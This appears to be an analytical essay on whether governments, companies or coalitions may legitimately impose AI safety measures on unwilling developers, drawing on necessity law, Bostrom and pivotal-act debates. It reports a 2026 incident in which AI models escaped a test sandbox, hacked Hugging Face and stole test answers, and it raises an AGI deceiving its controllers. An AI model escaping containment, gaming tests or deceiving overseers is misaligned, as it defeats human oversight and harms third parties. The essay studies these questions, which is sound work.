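# The legitimacy of enforcing AI safety on unwilling developers

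## What it means for a few to enforce AI safety on the rest

Enforcing AI safety on unwilling developers means making them follow a safety measure they have not agreed to. The enforcer might be one government or several, a rival company, a group of companies or a body of experts. It can use law, control of something developers need, or force. Persuading a developer or restraining oneself is not enforcement. The idea attracts people who believe that advanced AI could do very large-scale harm and that most of its developers will not restrain themselves. If they are right, a small group might be able to protect everyone by overruling most of the field, and the dispute is about whether doing so would be legitimate.

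The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and Chinese developers are close behind. A training run for a new model uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It is expensive and depends on outside suppliers, which gives other people a chance to obstruct it.

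Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the main fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): that people will lose control of AI systems, that criminals or terrorists will use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that AI will badly disrupt the economy. Arguments for enforcement rely mostly on the fear of losing control. That fear rests on two ideas, which Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, sometimes in ways that appear only once the system has more freedom to act. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems take over the design and training of their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than humans could.

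An incident in July 2026 made the first of these less hypothetical. OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a group of equally misaligned but more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet. Plenty of people in the industry and in government would weigh that forecast differently.

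### Why a cautious developer may not slow down alone

An example with invented numbers helps explain why some developers share these fears and still carry on at speed. Suppose that ten developers each consider skipping a month of safety tests. Skipping gains a developer 5 units, because its model reaches customers sooner, but adds 10 units of expected harm, spread evenly across all ten. Each developer bears only 1 unit of the harm it adds, so it comes out 4 ahead by skipping, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten skip, each gains 5 and bears 10, leaving them all worse off than if they had all tested.

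This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. The real situation is worse than the arithmetic in one respect, because most of the harm would fall on people who don't build AI. Even a deal that suited all ten developers could leave the public with more risk than it would choose.

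A developer with a lead can use some of it to be cautious, but the lead is short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a very substantial delay, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, then, a leading company acting alone can delay for weeks, perhaps months, but certainly not for the extra year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk.

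A chief executive isn't free to stop either. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide halt to the race to build AI more capable than humans. A page on its website, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, gives the example of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. If he tried to shut the company down, its backers might well replace him, and if he succeeded, a competitor would carry on in its place. Companies in ordinary industries face a milder version of this pressure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max airliner, and people died as a result.

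Competition explains only part of the reluctance. Axios puts the share of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40 per cent, and many in Washington fear that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Some developers also think slowing is wrong because it postpones medical and economic benefits. "The reluctant field", the majority of developers who do not want a given measure, therefore contains two groups. One would accept the measure if rivals had to accept it too. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text, in which they describe every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure". They spoke as employees, and they asked for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. The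 other group would refuse even if everyone else agreed. A rule that binds all developers gives the first group an assurance about rivals that it could not get alone, but overrides the judgement of the second. Most of the hard questions about legitimacy concern that second group.

### From example to force

People who want others to be more careful have a range of means, which can be ordered from least to most coercive.

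The first way for a few companies to influence the rest is by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that careful practice is possible and market pressure pushes the others to copy it. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. The evidence is his own recollection. He also admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into both the Race to the Top and the race to build AI faster.

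A developer can go further by making a conditional promise to stop or slow down if all the others do. thezvi wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a promise suits the dilemma above because the developer gives up nothing until the others join, but it does not bind developers that never make it.

Some firms can also agree on common rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources, but warns that antitrust law, which stops competitors from combining against their customers, may deter even useful cooperation. An agreement to release products more slowly looks much like the cartels that antitrust law exists to break up. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*,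 still wants companies to set standards together while legislation catches up, but accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

Self-restraint leaves every developer free to say no. Enforcement begins when a measure is imposed on a developer that has refused it. A single agreement can involve both. Five companies that promise one another to test their models for longer are restraining themselves, but if they also arrange for a sixth to lose its supply of computing power until it does the same, they are enforcing the measure on that company.

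Controlling access to chips or cloud computing is the mildest means beyond that line. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and make it steadily less attractive to stay outside. His main aim there is to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, but the same controls would also help enforce a safety rule, since a developer without chips cannot train a frontier model. The developer would remain formally free, because nobody would be ordering it to do anything.

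A few governments do give developers orders through law. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI described recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies as a warning shot. Amodei would go further than requiring publication. He wants outside assessors to test the most powerful models, and he wants a government agency, modeled on the one that certifies aircraft, to be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw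 "superintelligent" AI. Governments can also act with very little law. Nolan describes how, in the summer of 2026, the US government acted under few published rules when it used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another model.

Sabotage and force are the most extreme means of enforcement. A state might bomb a data centre, or a company might corrupt a rival's training run. Another example is what some writers call a pivotal act, an action by one AI project that permanently prevents others from building dangerous AI. Philosophers have usually held that public force exists to suppress private force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion surveys classic accounts in which the state may coerce mainly to prevent private violence and to punish people who break their agreements. A company that sabotages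 its rival claims a power that most people grant only to governments, partly to prevent companies from using it.

This order sorts the means by kind, and their severity does not always follow it. A law that requires a developer to publish a summary burdens it far less than a complete loss of chips would.

### One blocked training run, three questions

Suppose that a company owns data centres and also trains frontier models. A competitor rents computing power from it. The company learns that the competitor is about to train a model which, in the company's view, could escape human control, and it cuts off the power. (Nothing in the contract allows this. If the competitor had accepted such a clause, it would have agreed to the measure.)

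Whether it was right to stop the run depends on how dangerous the model would have been and whether a lesser step, such as another round of tests, would have been enough. Whether this company had the right to stop it is a separate question, because the company profits from the competitor's failure, nobody appointed it, and the competitor has no one to appeal to. A third question is whether the competitor and the rest of the field will comply. They may, or they may rent machines elsewhere and keep quiet about their plans. The answers to these questions are independent, so the company may have had no right to stop the run even if the model was as dangerous as the company feared.

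The public argument is split in the same way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and thinks an outright race among a handful of unconstrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objects to Amodei being the one to propose the remedy, noting that Amodei's company is currently winning. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* goes further and would give AI companies neither a vote nor a veto. Amodei doubts that either companies or governments can safely hold full control over AI, and wants checks on both.

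Legitimacy is the enforcer's right to impose a measure, and philosophers disagree about how closely that right depends on whether the measure is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, while Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just order in the wrong way. On either view, a safety measure can be good even if the enforcer has no right to impose it. Most of this theory concerns public bodies. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, treats legitimacy as a ruling organisation's standing to exercise power, and gives states, international agencies and municipalities as examples. It is an open question whether a company could have that standing.

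Acceptance means that those whom the measure binds, and the public, treat the enforcer as entitled to impose it. The sociologist Max Weber called this belief "legitimacy", and much social science still does, which causes much confusion. Weber traced the belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal procedure, and he thought it produced steadier obedience than self-interest or habit. Acceptance is also narrower than compliance. A developer may obey an enforcer it despises because it fears losing its supply of chips, but it will look for another supplier. An enforcer may be defied even if it has the right to impose a measure, or obeyed without that right. Still, acceptance and the right to enforce are not wholly independent, since some theorists, including David Beetham, hold that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their own beliefs.

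A right to take control in an emergency is narrower than a general right to give orders. A passenger who seizes the steering wheel when the driver faints is justified, but she does not gain the right to choose the route for the rest of the week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three meanings of political authority. The weakest is a liberty to issue orders and back them with force, which leaves others with no duty to obey. A stronger one is the power to create duties by giving orders. The strongest combines both with a right to rule, which others have a duty to respect. Most theorists think that real authority gives people a reason to obey that comes from the source of the order, not its content. On this view, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour binds even a driver who could safely do 60.

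The company that cut off its competitor's computing power might be justified on that one occasion, as the passenger was, but continuing supervision of AI also requires the authority to set rules. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's proposed law might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. No calculation shows that 60 days is safe and 59 is not. A developer that disagrees with the figure has reason to follow it only if whoever set it had the authority to do so, and one justified act does not give anyone that authority, even if it succeeds.

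The dispute over who may enforce AI safety involves three main arguments. The first, from emergency, is that a grave and imminent danger can permit an act that would normally be wrong, if nothing else would avert the danger. The second, from expertise, is that those who understand a danger best should decide for those who understand it less. The third, from democratic consent, is that only people accountable to the public that bears the risk have the right to impose rules.

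Both sides can appeal to emergency, expertise and the other's lack of a democratic mandate. A would-be enforcer claims there is an emergency, and its opponents reply that falling behind China, or open sabotage between AI powers, is the more urgent danger. The enforcer cites scientists' warnings, and developers answer that nobody knows these systems better than the people who build them. Critics object that nobody elected the enforcer, but nobody elected the developers either, and the risk they take falls on everyone.

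## The argument from emergency

Someone who sees smoke coming from an empty house may break down the door, although she holds no office and the owner never gave her permission. People who want to enforce AI safety find this kind of case attractive because it needs no election or appointment. If the danger is bad enough, anyone able to stop it may do so. For a developer that refuses a safety measure, the argument has five premises:

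1. The developer is about to take a step, such as a training run, that carries a substantial chance of very grave harm to people outside the company.
2. The harm may come soon, and nobody could undo it afterwards.
3. Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiators need more time than remains.
4. No milder means would avert the harm.
5. Enforcement is proportionate, doing much less damage than it is likely to prevent.

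If all five premises hold, the enforcer may stop the developer on this occasion, even if it would ordinarily have no right to. The premises don't depend on who the enforcer is, so a rival company could use the argument as easily as a government could.

In the United States, at least, ordinary procedure is slow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve or block AI models, and that rulemaking might still lag behind the technology. The United States has often regulated only after a disaster. It created the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. But Mark and Scher, who both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, want lawmakers to act early enough to prevent an emergency, and they don't recommend bypassing procedure.

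It is harder to show that no milder means are available. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings. These are a litigant's claims, reported by a small outlet. If the report is right, a state can still sue a frontier developer, which counts against the claim that only sabotage or seizure is left. But the suit came four months after the attack. A suit that late can still punish a loss of control that did little damage, but it would not help against one that did a great deal.

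### Developers as a threat to third parties

A related argument treats enforcement as the defense of others. Criminal law generally allows a bystander to use reasonable force to protect someone else from an unlawful attack. An enforcer might similarly claim to be defending the billions of people whom developers expose to danger without asking them. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher, as saying that AI companies have "put a gun to all of our heads".

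The two arguments permit different amounts of harm. The owner of the burning house has done nothing wrong, so the rescuer should damage as little as she can. An attacker has less ground for complaint because he is the source of the danger. If a developer resembles an attacker, an enforcer could impose heavier losses on it than on a bystander, such as a cloud company or a customer.

Developers don't intend the harm, and some believe their work makes the world safer. An example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests that good intentions may not be enough. A careful driver who maintains his car well loses control through no fault of his own and heads towards a pedestrian. McMahan argues that the driver is liable to defensive force because he chose to drive, knowing that driving always puts others at some risk.

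A company preparing a training run is like a driver who is still parked, and nobody may slash the tyres of every careful driver in town. Almost everything people do exposes others to some risk without their consent, so the lack of consent can't justify enforcement by itself. The risk also has to be much larger than those people ordinarily put up with, and developers dispute that it is. A defender also normally has to respect the wishes of the person she is defending, and many of the people whom AI endangers use it every day and might not want it taken away.

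### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the most developed argument that some technologies would require extraordinary enforcement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

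Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing highly illegal acts, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people have such a wide range of motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

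Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people some would use it, and threats of punishment would not deter those willing to die. The state would have to catch them while they were preparing, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. In his extreme version everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. He doesn't claim that this would be worth it overall. He warns that such a system would take years to build, and there might be only hours or days of warning. A government could build it early and hold it in reserve, but he accepts that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

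Bostrom's case for preventive policing fits frontier AI poorly, because it concerns acts that a very large supermajority of people strongly condemn, such as blowing up a city. Training an AI model is legal, and most frontier developers want to go on doing it. Frontier AI is closer to what he calls a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. He names AI as one possible source. He also imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wished that everyone could wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would build one first. Companies that race each other while fearing the result are in much the same position.

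Bostrom's remedy for this kind of danger is global governance strong enough to bind every state. He adds that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. So he offers a reason to want a powerful enforcer to exist, but leaves open whether it would have any right to act. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom shares some of that worry, writing that political progress might end for good if a bad ideology captured a world government.

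### What the law of necessity requires

Bostrom describes dangers that would justify drastic action but gives no test for recognising one in time. International law has such a test in the plea of necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set it out in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. Because the articles cover only the conduct of states, they could apply directly to a government that broke a treaty to stop another country's AI project, but only by analogy to a company.

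Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can plead necessity for breaching an international obligation only if the breach is the sole way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation excludes it or if the state contributed to the emergency.

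The argument from emergency requires an essential interest in grave peril. Protecting a population from mass death clearly qualifies, but protecting a country's lead in AI probably would not, although officials might well describe it as a matter of national survival.

The act must be the only way to avert the danger. The Commission's commentary discusses the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. The British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, but only after other efforts had failed. An AI enforcer would likewise have to try lawful means first, such as asking for more tests or taking its evidence to a regulator. It could not skip them for being slower or more expensive if they could still work.

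The leading case on imminent peril is the International Court of Justice's 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment, which applied an earlier draft of the same rule. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, fearing damage to wetlands and to Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It held that a possibility of harm is not enough to make a peril imminent, but that a distant danger can qualify if it is established at the time to be certain and inevitable. The Court found that the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain, and that it had other remedies, such as treating the water.

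On Amodei's forecast, the danger from AI may be only months away, but nobody can show that it is certain. The Commission's commentary allows some uncertainty, provided that the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril. American courts are similarly strict when the government tries to stop people from publishing research. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and might have to convince a court that misaligned AI is one.

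Opponents of enforcement can therefore object that the danger isn't imminent. The best reply comes from criminal law, where the legal scholar Paul Robinson imagined a ship that springs a slow leak soon after leaving port. The captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. The ship won't sink for two days, but by then it will be too far from land, so the crew must mutiny now to save themselves. On this view, the test is how soon the last chance to act will pass. Bostrom strengthens the reply by arguing that by the time everyone can see a danger, it may be too late to put protections in place.

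I find the ship persuasive as an objection to a rigid idea of imminence, but it doesn't settle the case of AI.

 
The crew can see the water coming in, whereas developers and their critics disagree about whether there is a leak.

The act must not seriously harm another essential interest. Delaying one training run by a month would probably meet this condition, but permanently depriving a country of advanced chips might not, particularly if its government regards AI as vital to its defence. An act that risked war would also threaten the interests of the international community.

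A state can plead necessity only if the obligation it breached leaves room for the plea. Some rules, such as the law of war, already take emergencies into account. ICRC's *Necessity defence* explains that the law of war allows the plea only where its rules explicitly provide for it. If an AI treaty had its own emergency procedure, a member that ignored the procedure could hardly plead necessity instead.

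Hungary would also have failed the condition that a state must not have contributed to the emergency it invokes. In 1983 it asked to slow the works down, mainly for economic reasons. In 1989 it asked to speed them up, then suspended them three months later. The Court held that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation on which it relied.

By analogy, an AI company would struggle to meet this last condition. A frontier developer that shuts down a rival's training run has probably helped to create the race that makes the run dangerous. The condition is justified because without it a company could build up a danger and then claim special powers to deal with it. The same objection might apply to a government that had subsidised the race, but it would not apply to a country without a frontier AI industry.

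It would still be odd for the public to lose its protection because its protector was partly to blame for the danger. Someone who carelessly starts a fire should help put it out, but she can't use the fire as an excuse not to pay for the doors she breaks. A sensible version of the bar would let the company act when nobody else could, but make it compensate the rival and hand over control as soon as possible. The Commission's articles take a broadly similar approach to states. Even if a state's plea succeeds, it may still owe compensation, and its original duty resumes when the danger has passed.

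### A padlocked door in San Francisco

Protesters have already tried a version of this plea. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, a member of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat by nonviolent means. On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the prosecution's account in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, and they refused.

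One of them, a retired teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge then dismissed one count, interference with a business, on free-speech grounds. She was sentenced to 14 days and had to serve seven.

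IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity': First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest* reports that the jury rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary. It is unclear whether the judge formally instructed jurors to consider the defence, so the verdict may be weak evidence of what they thought of the danger. They could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted her. California's standard test for necessity resembles Article 25. It requires an emergency to which the defendant did not substantially contribute, no adequate legal alternative, and an act that does not create a greater danger. Blocking one office door for a few hours was unlikely to stop AI development, and lawful protest was available a few feet away. Kaufmyn now wants to pressure legislators because, she told Gazetteer SF, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

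A cloud company that could stop a dangerous training run could more plausibly claim that its act was effective, but it could also do far more damage if it was wrong.

### When enforcement is worth the risk

Whether enforcement is proportionate depends partly on whether it reduces expected harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm (all the numbers here are invented). Without enforcement, a planned training run has a 2 per cent chance of causing it, so the expected harm is 20. Enforcement halves that chance, which reduces the expected harm from the run to 10. But enforcement also delays useful products, which is certain to cause 2 units of harm. And it has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an equally large catastrophe itself, perhaps because a rival government retaliates or because developers move to secret sites and abandon their safety tests. That adds another 5, so the total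 expected harm with enforcement is 17, slightly less than the 20 expected without it.

| Change to the example | Expected loss without enforcement | Expected loss with enforcement | Lower loss |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 20 | 17 | Enforce |
| Delay costs 4 units, not 2 | 20 | 19 | Enforce |
| The run's risk is 1%, which enforcement halves | 10 | 12 | Refrain |
| Enforcement's own risk is 1%, not 0.5% | 20 | 22 | Refrain |
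| The catastrophe is ten times worse | 200 | 152 | Enforce |
| The catastrophe is ten times worse and enforcement's own risk is 1% | 200 | 202 | Refrain |

As the last row shows, if enforcement can also end in catastrophe, a worse catastrophe increases the loss both with and without enforcement. The severity of human extinction is therefore not enough to justify almost any measure against it, though people often argue that it is.

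A little algebra shows why. Call the chance of catastrophe *p* without enforcement and *r* with it, the chance that enforcement causes its own catastrophe *q*, the cost of delay *C* and the size of either catastrophe *H*. Enforcement has the lower expected loss when

*p* − *r* > *q* + *C*/*H*.

As *H* grows, the loss from delay matters less, and whether enforcement is justified depends on whether it removes more risk than it adds. In the original example, enforcement removes one percentage point of risk, so it is worth doing only if its own risk is below 0.8 per cent. Nobody can currently estimate either figure that precisely.

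How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on the means of enforcement. If the worst result of enforcement were only a tenth as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, a risk as high as 8 per cent could be acceptable. This is why withholding computing power is easier to defend than bombing a data centre. Another problem is that if several groups can each act alone, the one with the most alarming estimate of the danger is likely to act first, a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

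### Who declares the emergency, and when it ends

An obvious objection is that the enforcer decides for itself whether there is an emergency. A company can announce that its rival's model is dangerous, switch off the rival's computers and then cite that announcement as the justification. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. A defender of enforcement can reply that somebody has to act before a court can sit, and that a court can review the act later. That reply works if a court can put the mistake right, as with a month's delay, but not if the enforcer has destroyed the rival's model or started a conflict.

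An older constitutional safeguard is to separate the power to declare an emergency from the power to act on it. In the Roman Republic, a consul, normally on the Senate's advice, appointed a dictator to deal with a specific crisis for at most six months. The dictator had very wide powers but did not decide whether there was an emergency. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) treats this separation as the central feature of the Roman model. The safeguard lasted for centuries, but it depended on people observing it. Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar eventually held it for life, shortly before the Republic collapsed.

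For AI, separation would mean that one body decided whether a model was dangerous enough to stop and another body stopped it. The United States often combines the two roles. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president both declares an emergency and uses the powers this unlocks. Mark and Scher think emergency legislation may already allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, so the two roles could already be combined for AI.

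Another objection is that an AI emergency, unlike a flood, might never end. Each new model could be more dangerous than the last, so an enforcer could always cite the next one as a reason to keep its powers. In the United States, President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, so ending one may take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

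Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), would reverse that burden. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed letting the executive act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. In a chamber of 100 members, 21 opponents could therefore end the emergency after about half a year. A temporary ban on large training runs could work the same way.

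Ackerman designed his scheme for a shock that fades, but the danger from AI might keep growing. In that case, 21 sceptics could end a ban when it mattered most. He would probably reply that six months is long enough to pass an ordinary law, which needs only a normal majority and comes with the usual rights of appeal. Mark and Scher's doubts about the speed of American lawmaking weaken that reply.

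A company has no senate to appoint it and no legislature to withdraw its powers. It could imitate some of these limits by letting an outside panel decide whether a rival's model was dangerous and by publishing the criteria in advance. It could also restore service after a fixed period unless a court or regulator agreed to an extension. But the rival would not have chosen the panel, and the company could still ignore it.

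## Proposals to stop other developers without their agreement

Anyone who wants to stop AI developers without their agreement has to specify who would do it. The candidates range from a single AI project to a coalition of most of the world's governments, and none of the plans has been put into practice. Several of the best known come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods.

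### One project acts for everyone

In June 2022 Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people. He writes that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. A careful developer that builds only a weak, harmless system therefore protects nobody, he argues, because a careless one will build the dangerous kind soon afterwards. If all the leading developers held back, they would only gain time, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. He concludes that the first developer with an AGI it can direct must use it for a pivotal act, a very large task that prevents everyone else from building an unsafe AGI.

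His usual example of such a task is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He doesn't name a real candidate, because every one he knows of is outside what people can respectably discuss. That makes it hard to judge whether the act would be legitimate, because people can't agree to a plan or argue against it without knowing what it is.

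Yudkowsky also thinks that no mild pivotal act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is too weak to stop every other project. The enforcer would have to run a system that could kill everyone and rely on having designed it safely. He would accept an AGI that did the job with a slightly less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks extinction is close to certain otherwise. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks a failed pivotal act would kill everyone, would conclude that the act might make extinction almost five times more likely. Both people would bear the risk, but whoever ran the AGI would decide whether to take it.

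The AI researcher Andrew Critch had attacked this way of thinking two months earlier, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people make the following argument, and at least a dozen who proposed such acts told him they weren't joking:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
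3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that in the second he would write "the world allows" in place of "the group allows". His main objection is that the premises show that somebody has to stop the other projects, but not that the developer has to do it. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who are neutral in the race and had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help to make rules, so no company has to do everything alone at the last minute.

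Critch also expects the plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to disable its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with it. Recruits who question the plan will seem disloyal. Employees who leave will take their knowledge of the plan with them, so rivals will learn that the company is willing to invade their property, and they may fear for their safety. Frightened rivals will race harder and take more risks. If the company does get the technology it wanted, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can put up a defence. Critch offers no cases to support these forecasts, but they follow from ordinary incentives, and if he is right, the plan makes the race more dangerous even though it was meant to end it.

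Critch thinks humanity should have a way to disable AI hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or a country developing one recklessly. But he objects to AI companies planning to build it. Besides the distrust this would cause, a company would probably have its own AGI carry out the intervention, and that AGI might be deceiving the people who thought they controlled it.

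A reader replied beneath the post that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader said that people who contemplate pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about AGI and most organisations don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. On this view, they are more pessimistic than Critch about how institutions respond to evidence, but they have committed no fallacy. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argued similarly later in 2022 in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since there isn't one, he thinks the task falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it.

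Since 2022, states have passed laws on frontier AI and the federal government has suspended two Anthropic models. These actions fall far short of stopping every dangerous project, but they weaken the case for a company to plan as though no government will ever act.

### Rival states threaten each other's projects

Governments already employ people to interfere with other countries' technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers could disable one another's AI projects fairly easily, and that knowing this may restrain them all. A state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

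Suppose country A is rushing to build superintelligence. Country B, like everyone else, is in danger if A loses control of it, and B is at A's mercy if A keeps control. B therefore has a reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects, and A knows this. B could spy on the project, interfere with it covertly, launch an open cyberattack or, at the extreme, physically attack a data centre, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think a physical attack is probably unnecessary. They also doubt that A could protect itself. A very large data centre would take several times as long to build underground as an ordinary one takes to build, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it.

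*Superintelligence Strategy* favours deterrence over a voluntary moratorium or an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first. It argues that a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a halt, and because no country could check that the others had stopped. In its view, a crash programme would be visible from space, and China would be unlikely to wait for the result, whereas deterrence requires no long treaty negotiations as long as governments understand the standoff they are in.

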